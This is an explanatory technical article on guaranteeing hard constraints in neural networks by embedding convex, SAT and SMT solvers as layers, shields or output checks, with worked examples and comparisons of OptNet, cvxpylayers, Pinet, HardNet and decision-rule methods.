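# Embedding Symbolic Solvers in Neural Networks to Guarantee Hard Constraints

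## What it means to guarantee a hard constraint

A neural network that performs well on average can still produce answers that break a rule on some inputs. A network that schedules power stations may assign one of them more output than it can deliver, and a language model that handles refunds may grant one above the permitted limit. A *solver* is a program that finds a value satisfying stated conditions, or the best such value, or reports that none exists. Engineers combine the two, using the network for tasks that nobody can write down as rules, such as forecasting demand or reading a customer's letter, and the solver to enforce explicit rules. The aim is a system that cannot output a violation, rather than one that rarely does.

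### Training, and why penalties leave violations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It computes its output in successive layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. We write $\theta$ for the weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for the output on input $x$. Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases, so moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the loss and multiplies the rates of change of the individual steps using the chain rule.

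Tao, Tong and Tan (2026), in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, work through the procedure for a squared error, and a version with one weight $w$ shows how it works. Suppose the network outputs $2w$ and the correct answer is 6. With $w = 1$, the output is 2, the error is $-4$, and the loss, half the squared error, is 8. Working backwards, the loss changes with the error at rate $-4$ and the error changes with $w$ at rate 2, so the gradient is $-8$. Moving $w$ against the gradient by one tenth of its size raises $w$ to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 2.88. Large networks repeat this for billions of weights. In *end-to-end training*, all the trainable parts adjust together from the error of the final output, with no labels for the steps in between. Every step must then supply a usable rate of change, which a solver does not do automatically.

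Two power stations must together produce exactly the $x$ megawatts demanded, and each can produce between 0 and 60. The *feasible set* $C(x)$ contains every output that satisfies all the constraints for the input $x$. This set depends on the input, so the schedule (60, 40) is feasible when demand is 100 but infeasible when demand is 90. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every output must satisfy. A *soft constraint* is added to the training loss as a penalty, and the trained network may still violate it. Soft constraints are among the earliest ways of putting expert knowledge into a network, according to *ENFORCE* (2025), and they remain popular because they can express almost any condition and require no other changes to the training procedure.

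Some of the remaining violations result from the form of the penalty. Suppose the training target for an output $y$ is 2, but a rule forbids values above 1. A common penalty adds $\rho$ times the squared excess to the loss, which becomes $(y-2)^2 + \rho\,\max(0, y-1)^2$. The minimum is at $y = 1 + 1/(1+\rho)$, which is 1.1 for a penalty weight of 9, 1.01 for a weight of 99, and above 1 for every finite weight. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) explains that the same holds for quadratic penalties generally. A penalty proportional to the excess itself can enforce the rule exactly at a finite weight, and in this example a weight of 2 is enough.

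Finding a sufficient penalty weight is harder in a real network, and for one widespread kind of penalty there may be none. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) examine penalties that add the constrained quantity itself, times a fixed weight $c$, to the loss. Their example is to minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With the limit at ½, the right answer is $x = \pi/6$. Minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ when $c$ is below 1, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and 0 when $c$ is above 1, where the constraint holds but $\cos x$ is as large as it can be. Penalizing only the excess over ½ would give the right answer once $c$ passed about 1.73, but for a large network nobody knows the required weight beforehand, and each guess requires a training run. In one case they describe, the search took seven runs. Ramirez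 and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the weight during training, and they acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data.

A penalty acts only at the points where the training program evaluates it, so it cannot guarantee that a constraint holds elsewhere. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* includes an experiment in which a fitted curve should never slope downwards. The penalty, evaluated on a fixed grid, fell to zero while the curve still sloped downwards between grid points. Choosing the penalty weight by prediction accuracy can also leave most of the violation in place. In a model of a chemical distillation process, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) measured a violation of 0.239 with no penalty. The penalty weight with the lowest prediction error on held-out data reduced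 it to 0.205, or by about 14%.

### Three families of solver

*Convex optimization* minimizes bowl-shaped objectives over sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, so a solver cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. In the power station example, demand is 100 and a network proposes (70, 40), which exceeds demand by 10 and overloads the first station. *Projection* replaces an output with the nearest feasible point, here (60, 40). Taking 5 from each station would give (65, 35), which still exceeds the first station's limit. Convex solvers usually approach the answer in small numerical steps and stop once the remaining violation is below a chosen size, called the *tolerance*.

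*SAT*, short for satisfiability, concerns variables that are either true or false. The question is whether some assignment makes a whole logical formula true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false satisfies all four brackets, or *clauses*. Other formulas have no solution. The clauses $(d \lor e)$ and $(\lnot d \lor e)$ together force $e$ to be true, $(b \lor \lnot e)$ and $(\lnot b \lor \lnot e)$ force it to be false, and a solver given all four reports that they are unsatisfiable.

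*SMT*, satisfiability modulo theories, is the same problem for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays, strings and other data. A refund policy might require that the amount be at most 100 or that a manager approve it. If the amount is 250, an SMT solver finds that the formula can be true only with approval. If the formula also states that no manager approved, the solver reports that no solution exists, so the refund breaks the policy.

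SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to illustrate the gap between checking a solution and finding one. Checking a completed grid takes seconds, but filling one in may take a long time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that every problem in NP can be translated efficiently into SAT. A method that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length) would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, though the question was still open in December 2026.

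That autumn, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The hypothesis held that SAT with three variables per clause needs time $2^{cn}$ for $n$ variables and some fixed $c > 0$. The proofs did not help users of solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

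NP-completeness describes the worst case over all formulas, so solvers can still do well on the formulas people actually have. The largest formulas in the first SAT competition, in 1991, had 215 variables, and *Modern SAT Solving* (Fichte, 2026) puts today's figure at 15 to 20 million. Much of the gain comes from conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver finds the cause and adds a clause that rules it out for the rest of the search. Formulas from industry also have structure that random ones lack, although researchers do not fully understand why clause learning works so well on them.

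When a solver returns an assignment, anyone can check it against the formula. But whatever the deadline, some formulas will take longer to solve, and Fichte and colleagues warn that a solver may not answer within a reasonable time. A system with hard constraints therefore needs a rule for what to do when the solver runs out of time. The system preserves the guarantee if it withholds the output or substitutes one already known to be feasible, but not if it lets the unchecked output through.

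### The guarantee as a formula

A *guarantee by construction* holds because of how someone built the system, whatever its weights turn out to be:

$$\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and all weights } \theta: \quad f_\theta(x) \in C(x).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the complete system, including the solver. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a system by projecting an ordinary network's raw output onto the feasible set $C(x)$. The projection always returns a point in $C(x)$, so in theory the guarantee holds for the network whatever its weights, even before training.

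The proof requires a nonempty feasible set and a solver that runs to completion. The solver in *Pinet*, however, runs for a limited number of steps. Equalities, such as total output matching demand, hold after every step, but inequalities, such as a station's maximum, hold only approximately, to any desired accuracy given enough steps. This gives a slightly weaker guarantee, that the output is within a small distance of $C(x)$. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for nonlinear constraints, which are satisfied to arbitrary tolerance under certain regularity conditions.

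Even the exact formula doesn't ensure that the schedule is economical or that the constraints are correct. A scheduler that always split demand equally would satisfy the formula for any demand up to 120, but would waste money whenever one station was cheaper to run. The set $C(x)$ comes from the *specification*, the formal statement of what is required, which the solver does not check. If an engineer enters 80 for a station whose true limit is 60, the system will always enforce the limit of 80.

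Three weaker assurances are often also called guarantees. One is formal verification of a trained network, which fixes the weights at their final values and proves that the outputs are feasible for all inputs in a stated region. The proof can be as rigorous as any in mathematics, but it applies only to those weights, so it doesn't cover the network after retraining.

Under a statistical bound, the chance of a violation is below some $\varepsilon$, with confidence of, say, 95%, for inputs drawn from the same source as the test data. Learning theory has such results for training under constraints. *CG4AI* (2026) cites work by Chamon and Ribeiro showing that any class of functions learnable in this probabilistic sense stays learnable when constraints are added. Violations remain possible, and the bound does not apply to inputs from another source, such as a person searching for one that causes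 a violation.

A good test score is weaker still, since it covers only the inputs tried. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, reports that a language-model agent with access to a solver reached 100% on a benchmark of 101 constraint problems, averaged over three runs, compared with about 70% for the best fixed workflow. But even if the problems were a random sample of those the agent will face, 101 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

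### Where the solver sits

The solver can be part of the network, as a *solver layer*, a layer whose output the solver computes. The simplest example is projection at the output. A solver layer can also sit in the middle of the network, where it constrains an intermediate result, but then the final output satisfies the formula only if no later layer moves the result out of the feasible set.

Systems that act repeatedly, such as robots, can use a solver to help choose each action. A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that could lead the system to violate a stated safety rule. The shield must account for future states, because a car at a safe distance from a wall may already be moving too fast to stop. It therefore relies on a *world model*, a formal description of how the environment responds to actions, and the shield's guarantee holds only to the extent that this description is accurate.

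The solver can also run outside the model and check actions before they take effect. For example, a language model drafts a refund, an SMT solver checks the draft against the policy, and the payment system accepts only drafts that pass. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it suits models that companies offer only as a service. Szeider's tutorial summarizes the division of labour as "let the LLM propose, let the solver check". In the agents it describes, however, the language model decides whether and when to call the solver. This can raise accuracy, as the benchmark result suggests, but a guarantee requires every action to pass a check, including those the model would have sent without one.

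The parts of this technology were developed decades apart. The search procedure behind SAT solvers dates from the early 1960s, and the solvers GRASP and Chaff made it practical for industrial problems around 2000. In 2017, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter's OptNet placed a convex optimization problem inside a neural network as a layer. Shields for learned behaviour appeared around the same time, and SATNet (2019) and SMTLayer (2023) brought logical solvers into training. The boundary check became pressing later, once language models began to call outside tools. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for such tools, in November 2024, and by 2025 Szeider had used it to connect language models to SAT and SMT solvers.

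## Layers that solve a convex optimization problem

Backpropagating through a solver layer requires the derivatives of the solver's answer with respect to its inputs. Most solvers iterate until the remaining error is small enough, and differentiating through many iterations is awkward and computationally intensive. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) instead differentiates the equations that the final answer satisfies.

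### OptNet: from the answer to its gradient

An OptNet layer outputs the vector $y$ that solves a *quadratic program*:

$$\min_y \ \tfrac12\, y^\top Q y + q^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ay = b, \quad Gy \le h.$$

Each row of $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, is one equality, and each row of $G$, with the matching entry of $h$, is one inequality. The matrix $Q$ sets the shape of the objective, and $q$ shifts it. Projection is the case where $Q$ is the identity matrix and $q = -r$, where $r$ is the network's raw output. The objective is then half the squared distance from $y$ to $r$, apart from a constant that does not affect the solution.

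Suppose two outputs must satisfy $y_1 + y_2 = 10$ and each must lie between 0 and 7. If the raw output is (8, 5), the total is 3 too high. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives (6.5, 3.5), which is within the limits, so it is the nearest feasible point. If the raw output is (12, 4), subtracting 3 from each gives (9, 1), which exceeds the upper limit, so the nearest feasible point is (7, 3) instead.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations and inequalities that hold at the optimal solution of a convex problem like this one and nowhere else. They include a number called a *multiplier* for each constraint, written $\nu$ for the equalities and $\lambda$ for the inequalities.

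$$\begin{aligned} Qy + q + A^\top \nu + G^\top \lambda &= 0 \\ Ay = b, \quad Gy &\le h, \quad \lambda \ge 0 \\ \lambda_i\,(Gy - h)_i &= 0 \quad \text{for every inequality } i \end{aligned}$$

In the first line, $Qy + q$ is the gradient of the objective, which for a projection is just $y - r$. The other two terms are the forces that the constraints exert on the answer, and all three terms must sum to zero. For the raw output (8, 5), $y - r$ is (−1.5, −1.5), and the equality alone cancels it with $\nu = 1.5$. For (12, 4), $y - r$ is (−5, −1). The equality contributes $\nu = 1$ to both coordinates, and the limit $y_1 \le 7$ contributes the remaining 4 to the first through its multiplier. The second line repeats the constraints and requires that an inequality push only inwards. The last line, *complementary slackness*, allows an inequality to push only when the answer is exactly at its limit.

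OptNet finds $y$ with an interior-point method. The method gives each inequality a slack variable, which measures how far the left side is below its limit. It takes steps that shrink the errors in the KKT conditions while keeping the slacks and multipliers positive. Each step requires solving a linear system.

The gradient comes from asking how the answer must move for the conditions to stay true when the data change slightly. If only $q$ changes, by $dq$, differentiating the equations gives

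$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & G^\top & A^\top \\ D(\lambda)G & D(Gy-h) & 0 \\ A & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} dy \\ d\lambda \\ d\nu \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -dq \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $D(\cdot)$ places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. The middle row sorts the inequalities. One with room to spare has $\lambda_i = 0$, so its multiplier stays at zero and it drops out. One that is pushing has no room, so the row reduces to $G_i\,dy = 0$ and the answer cannot leave the limit.

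At (8, 5) no limit pushes. The equations reduce to $dy_1 + dy_2 = 0$ and $dy = dr - d\nu\,(1,1)$, and solving them gives the *Jacobian*, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Raising the first raw number from 8 to 8.2 changes the answer from (6.5, 3.5) to (6.6, 3.4), which matches the table. At the input (12, 4), the limit on $y_1$ is active, so $dy_1 = 0$, and because the total is fixed, $dy_2 = 0$ too. The Jacobian is therefore zero, so the network gets no training signal through the layer from that input.

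Training uses only the product of the Jacobian with one vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, and a single solve with the transposed matrix provides it. The same solve gives the gradients for all the other data. Suppose the loss rises at rate 1 with $y_1$. At (12, 4) the gradient with respect to the raw output is zero, but the gradient with respect to the limit of 7 is 1, because raising that limit slightly would raise $y_1$ by the same amount. If $h$ is trainable, training will therefore change the limit, and the layer will still satisfy its constraints, but they will no longer match the specification. Amos and Kolter wanted trainable constraints because they hoped to learn them from examples, as they did with the rules of a small Sudoku. A system that has to enforce a given rule must compute $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$ from the input by a fixed formula.

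The Jacobian does not exist everywhere. The raw output (8, 4) projects to (7, 3), which is exactly at the limit, but the limit's multiplier is zero. Decreasing the first number slightly would move the answer at rate 0.5, while increasing it would not move the answer at all. The row for that limit in the matrix above is all zeros, so the equations have no unique solution. Amos and Kolter prove that such points have measure zero if $Q$ is positive definite (the bowl curves upwards in every direction) and the rows of $A$ are independent. Data drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never hit one.

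The backward step takes almost no extra computation, because the solver has already factorized nearly the same matrix in its last forward step. The forward step is slower, and its time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 dimensions on 2017 hardware. Their solver handled 128 problems at once on a graphics processor (GPU), each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver running on an ordinary processor, took 4.7 seconds.

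An optimization layer can be hard to train even when its gradient is correct. In one experiment, Amos and Kolter removed noise from signals with a standard smoothing method written as an optimization layer. Fine-tuning the method end to end reduced its test error from 16.5 to 14.4. When they trained the same layer from random initial values, its final test error was 53.3, compared with 29.8 for an ordinary network.

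### Beyond quadratic programs

Many convex constraints are not linear. For example, if an engine limits a vehicle's total acceleration to $c$, the two components of the acceleration must satisfy $\sqrt{y_1^2 + y_2^2} \le c$. This constraint describes a disc, which no finite set of linear inequalities can represent exactly. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to nearly any problem that can be written in CVXPY, a Python language for convex problems. The accompanying software, cvxpylayers, also converts each problem into the required standard form automatically. Users of earlier layers had to do this by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes.

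The software translates the problem into a *cone program*, which minimizes a linear objective while keeping a linear function of the variables inside a cone. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members, and suitable cones can express linear limits, limits on length and many others. The layer maps the user's parameters to the data of the cone program, solves the program, and maps the solution back to the user's variables. Agrawal and colleagues restrict the language so that both maps are always affine (linear plus a constant). Differentiating these maps amounts to transposing a stored matrix, and only the solver needs the implicit differentiation that OptNet used for quadratic programs. The restriction rarely prevents users from expressing a problem. For instance, the language forbids multiplying two parameters $p_1 p_2$, but a user can introduce a variable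 $s$, add the constraint $s = p_2$ and write $p_1 s$.

Where the derivative does not exist, cvxpylayers passes back a least-squares solution to the linear equations as a heuristic. Only training depends on it, so an error in the backward pass can make a network learn badly, but it cannot make the forward answer infeasible.

### Pinet: splitting a projection into easy pieces

A general solver does not exploit the fact that projection is an unusually simple problem. In the example, the feasible set is the overlap of a line, $y_1 + y_2 = 10$, and a square, both of which are easy to project onto. Projecting onto the line subtracts half the excess from each number, and projecting onto the square clips each number to the range from 0 to 7. However, doing one and then the other does not necessarily give the nearest feasible point. Clipping (12, 4) gives (7, 4), and projecting that onto the line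 gives (6.5, 3.5), which is feasible but farther from (12, 4) than (7, 3) is.

Grontas and colleagues use the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, an *operator splitting* method that combines the two easy projections so that they converge on the nearest point. It keeps a working vector $s$, and with one simple choice of settings it repeats

$$y \leftarrow \Pi_{\text{line}}(s), \qquad t \leftarrow \Pi_{\text{square}}\!\left(\tfrac12(2y - s + r)\right), \qquad s \leftarrow s + t - y,$$

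where $\Pi$ stands for projection onto the named set. Starting from $s = r = (12, 4)$, the successive values of $y$ are (9, 1), (8, 2), (7.5, 2.5) and (7.25, 2.75). Every one of them adds up to 10. The excess over the limit of 7 halves each time and is below 0.001 at the twelfth step. This is why Pinet's guarantee is weaker for inequalities. With linear constraints the error always shrinks geometrically in the end, at a rate that depends on the problem. With curved constraints it may shrink only in proportion to one over the number of steps.

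To handle an inequality that mixes several outputs, such as $Cy \le u$, Pinet adds auxiliary variables $w = Cy$. This equation becomes one of the equality constraints, and the limits on $w$ are again a box. Similar rewriting handles limits on length, as in the engine example, requirements that numbers be nonnegative and sum to one, and any intersection of these constraints.

For the backward pass, Pinet relies on the fact that at convergence another round leaves $s$ unchanged. If $\Phi$ denotes one round, then $s = \Phi(s, r)$, and differentiating both sides gives

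$$\left(I - \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s}\right) ds = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial r}\, dr.$$

An iterative method solves the transposed equations approximately, in at most 25 steps by default, and each step takes about as much computation as one forward round. Memory use does not grow with the number of forward rounds, as it would if the software recorded every round and differentiated through all of them. Grontas and colleagues compared the gradients with direct numerical estimates on two problem instances, and the discrepancy fell quickly as the number of backward steps increased.

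Much of the speed comes from preparing the problem before solving it. On problems with 1,000 variables, rescaling the rows and columns of the constraint matrix led the automatic tuning procedure to select 50 forward rounds instead of 350.

### HardNet: correcting linear constraints with a formula

Min and Azizan, in *HardNet* (the forerunner of HardNet++), do without iteration. They write all the constraints, equalities included, as $b^l \le Ay \le b^u$, with the same lower and upper bound for an equality. The layer then computes

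$$y = r + A^{+}\left[\max(0,\, b^l - Ar) - \max(0,\, Ar - b^u)\right], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

Since $AA^{+}$ is the identity, multiplying through by $A$ shows that a row value below its lower bound moves up to that bound, one above its upper bound moves down to that bound, and one already within its bounds stays the same. The matrix and the bounds may depend on the input.

For this to work, the feasible set must be nonempty and the rows of $A$ must be linearly independent for every input, so $A$ can have no more rows than there are outputs. The two-output example breaks this condition as written because it has three rows, one for the total and one for each output. With a total of 10, however, the limits on both outputs reduce to $3 \le y_1 \le 7$, which leaves two rows. HardNet then maps the raw output (8, 5) to (7, 3), which is feasible, although the nearest feasible point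 is (6.5, 3.5). It also maps (12, 4) to (7, 3), which is the same result as projection.

Rewriting the constraints cannot accommodate a third output with the same limits. If the total is still 10, the feasible set is a hexagon, but three independent rows can describe at most a four-sided figure. So the formula cannot always handle a schedule for even three power stations, each with a minimum and a maximum. For such cases, and for nonlinear constraints, Min and Azizan propose an ordinary projection computed by OptNet or cvxpylayers.

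Any such correction could prevent the network from learning the right function. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps the *universal approximation* property, the ability of sufficiently large networks to come as close as desired to any continuous function. Their theorem covers every target function that satisfies the constraints, provided the inputs come from a closed and bounded set and the matrix $A$ varies continuously with the input.

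Suppose a plain network is within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The target satisfies every bound, so wherever the network exceeds one, the excess is no larger than the gap between the two. The correction is therefore at most $\|A^{+}\|\,\|A\|\,\varepsilon$, and the corrected network is within $(1 + \|A^{+}\|\,\|A\|)\,\varepsilon$ of the target. The conditions of the theorem keep that factor bounded, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ brings the corrected network as close to the target as desired. The theorem establishes that good weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

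The factor can matter in practice. Suppose the correct answer is (5, 5) and the network proposes (6, 5), an error of 1. HardNet lowers the total by changing only the second number and returns (6, 4), which increases the error to about 1.4. Projection returns (5.5, 4.5), which reduces the error to about 0.7. Projection onto a convex set never moves an output farther from any feasible point, so it cannot increase the error when the correct answer is feasible.

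### Decision rules: blending with a safe answer

*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, NeurIPS 2025) does the optimization before deployment. It pairs an ordinary "task network" with a "safe network" whose output satisfies the constraints for every input in a declared range. At run time, the layer first uses a formula to adjust the task network's output so that it satisfies the equalities. If an inequality still fails, the layer moves the adjusted output in a straight line towards the safe network's output, just far enough to satisfy every constraint.

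If three outputs must total 10 and each must lie between 0 and 7, a safe answer is to split the total equally, 3.33 each. When the adjusted output is (9, 1, 0), its first value is 2 above the upper limit and the safe answer's is 3.67 below it, so the layer must move the output $2/(2 + 3.67)$, or about 35%, of the way to the safe answer. The result is roughly (7, 1.82, 1.18), while the nearest feasible point is (7, 2, 1).

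The safe network has to satisfy infinitely many conditions, one set for each possible input. Constante Flores and colleagues make this manageable by restricting the network to a linear function of the input, known in robust optimization as a *linear decision rule*. If linear inequalities define the range of inputs, a linear condition holds throughout the range exactly when it follows from a weighted sum of those inequalities. For example, if demand never exceeds 12, then half the demand never exceeds 6, so a rule that gives each of two stations half the demand respects a limit of 7. A single linear program finds both the weights and the rule with the largest margin from the limits. If the coefficients of the constraints also depend on the input, the search becomes a semidefinite program, which is a larger convex problem and may miss some rules that would work.

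The guarantee covers only inputs inside the declared range, and it requires a linear rule that is feasible across that whole range. In the power-grid experiments, the range extended 10% to 40% above and below normal demand, depending on the grid. An unprecedented peak in demand could fall outside the range, and the safe answer might then violate the constraints.

| Method | Constraints | Answer returned | Remaining violation | Computation per input |
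|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet | Linear | Nearest point, when set up as a projection | Numerical precision | Interior-point solve, cubic in size |
| cvxpylayers | Convex, as written in CVXPY | Nearest point, when set up as a projection | Within the solver's tolerance | Cone solve on an ordinary processor |
| Pinet | Linear, limits on length, and others with easy projections | Approximately the nearest point | None for equalities; shrinks with more rounds for inequalities | Typically tens or hundreds of cheap rounds |
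| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows | Feasible, not always nearest | Rounding error | One formula |
| Decision rules | Linear, with a safe linear rule for all declared inputs | Feasible, not always nearest | Rounding error | One formula, after one large solve in advance |

### Accuracy and speed in experiments

Min and Azizan, like Grontas and colleagues, tested their layer on a family of problems that Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter introduced in 2021 with a method called DC3. DC3 computes some of the outputs from the equalities and then takes a limited number of gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. The smaller problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the input sets the right-hand sides of the equalities. The harder version includes a sine term that makes the objective nonconvex. The layers can handle this because the objective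 serves as the training loss, and only the feasible set has to be convex. Using the objective as the loss also means that nobody has to solve problems in advance to create training data.

HardNet's solutions had an average objective of −14.10, about 1.3% short of the −14.28 found by IPOPT, a conventional solver for nonconvex problems. Min and Azizan measured no constraint violations. DC3 also satisfied the constraints but fell 12% short of IPOPT's objective. A network trained with penalties fell 8% short and violated all 50 equalities, by up to 0.4, while a plain network violated them by up to 15. HardNet processed the test set in 6.7 milliseconds, compared with nearly 1.2 seconds for IPOPT. HardNet took 22 minutes to train, the plain network just over one minute, and DC3 an hour. The benchmark has 50 equalities and 50 inequalities on 100 outputs, which is the maximum number of rows HardNet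 can handle.

Pinet came within 0.35% of the optimum on average after about four seconds of training on a GPU, and within 0.07% after 50 seconds. Its violations were zero to the five decimal places reported. With cvxpylayers in place of Pinet's own projection, the network reached almost the same accuracy (0.36%, with an average violation of 0.00005), but training took around ten minutes. These figures look better than HardNet's, but the comparison is rough because each team generated its own problem instances and used different hardware.

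Grontas and colleagues also built problems ten times as large, with 1,000 variables and 500 constraints of each kind. They counted a solution as optimal if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5% of the solver's. Pinet met that standard on the vast majority of test problems. DC3's violations on the large problems were too big for practical use. Another baseline computed the projection with JAXopt, a general-purpose optimization library for GPUs. It did better than DC3 but worse than Pinet, and took about 14 hours to train on the large problems.

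The table gives median running times for a single problem and for a batch of 1,024. The conventional solver is IPOPT for the nonconvex problems and OSQP for the convex ones, with OSQP set to reuse work between problems.

| Problems | Conventional solver | DC3 | JAXopt | Pinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex, 100 variables | 33 ms; 42 s | 1.9 ms; 2.0 ms | 13 ms; 0.14 s | 5.6 ms; 13 ms |
| Nonconvex, 1,000 variables | 10 s; 3 hours | 1.6 ms; 25 ms | 58 ms; 19 s | 6.3 ms; 0.28 s |
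| Convex, 100 variables | 0.6 ms; 0.62 s | 3.3 ms; 3.3 ms | 14 ms; 0.16 s | 5.5 ms; 13 ms |
| Convex, 1,000 variables | 60 ms; 62 s | 7.2 ms; 35 ms | 63 ms; 22 s | 6.3 ms; 0.28 s |

On a single small convex problem, the conventional solver is about nine times as fast as Pinet, and it returns the optimum. SCS, a conventional solver for cone programs, was also faster on a small problem with limits on length, taking 0.05 milliseconds while Pinet took 9. On a large one, SCS and Pinet were close, at 10.7 and 12.2 milliseconds. Pinet's clear advantage is in large batches and nonconvex objectives.

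The decision-rule experiments show a similar pattern. Constante Flores and colleagues tested a bond portfolio problem and five electricity grids, where the task is to choose the cheapest generator outputs under a linear model of the network. Their method never violated a constraint. On the largest grid, with 1,527 outputs, 452 equalities and 1,044 inequalities, its solutions cost 1% more than the optimum on average and 1.8% more at worst. The safe rule alone cost 11.5% more, and DC3 cost 19% more and violated constraints. The method took 2.5 milliseconds per problem on that grid, and Gurobi took 5.5. But Gurobi was always optimal, and it was faster on the three smallest grids and 14 times faster on the portfolio problem.

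Constante Flores and colleagues call HardNet's limit on the number of constraints unrealistic. But all six of their own problems have fewer constraints than outputs, and they did not compare against HardNet. HardNet might still not have worked on these problems, because the constraint rows might not be independent.

If the whole problem is convex and someone can write it down, there is often little reason to train a network. There is more reason to use a solver layer when part of the task has to be learned from data. In another experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points of an unknown curve, all with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, and tested them from −2 to 2. The curve had to avoid known regions. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, against 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a penalty-trained one, and its predictions never entered a forbidden region. HardNet could still use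 the constraints outside the training range, where they were the only information available about the curve.

Min and Azizan also trained a controller to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. They expressed the safety conditions as linear limits on each steering and speed command. HardNet satisfied these conditions throughout, with an average score of 519, where lower is better. A standard safe controller, which stays as close as possible to a preset plan, scored 948. The penalty-trained controller scored 480 but violated the safety conditions.

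Grontas and colleagues planned routes for fleets of up to 15 vehicles. In a separate test, they planned a route for one vehicle over 750 time steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints. They report example trajectories rather than error rates. The layer enforced the equations of motion, the start and end positions, and limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. It did not enforce a minimum distance between vehicles, so two vehicles could collide in a plan that satisfies every constraint in the layer. A minimum distance is not a convex constraint, because the set of positions at least a metre from another vehicle has a hole in it.

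## Nonconvex constraints and the limits of numerical solvers

Suppose a vehicle must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and a network places it inside, at (0.5, 0). The nearest allowed position is (1, 0). But (−1, 0) also satisfies the KKT conditions, with a multiplier of 0.75, although it is the farthest point on the circle. A solver that finds a KKT point of a nonconvex problem may therefore not have found the optimum. The projection can also be discontinuous. Every point on the circle is equally near the centre, and moving the network's output from slightly right of the centre to slightly left of it moves the projection from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so the projection has no derivative at the centre.

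A feasible set made of separate pieces causes the same jump. If a rule allows $y \le 3$ or $y \ge 7$, a raw output just below 5 goes to 3 and one just above 5 goes to 7. With many outputs, finding even one feasible point can be hard, because a system of quadratic equations can encode any SAT formula by using $y^2 = y$ to restrict each variable to 0 or 1.

### Why linearization stops short

The usual approach replaces each curved constraint with its *linearization*, the straight line or plane that touches it at the current point. The layer moves to satisfy the linearized constraint, linearizes again at the new point, and repeats. For the constraint $y^2 \le 4$, each step is

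$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \frac{y_k^2 - 4}{2y_k}.$$

Repeatedly linearizing the constraint $y^2 \le 4$, starting from a raw output of 3, gives the values 3, 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001. The values come within any tolerance of 2, but in exact arithmetic they never satisfy the constraint. The curve $y^2$ lies above each of its tangents, and the gap is the square of the step, so $y_{k+1}^2 = 4 + (y_{k+1} - y_k)^2$. The linearization causes this violation, not the feasible set, which is the interval from −2 to 2. Clipping would give an exact answer here, but most curved constraints have no such shortcut.

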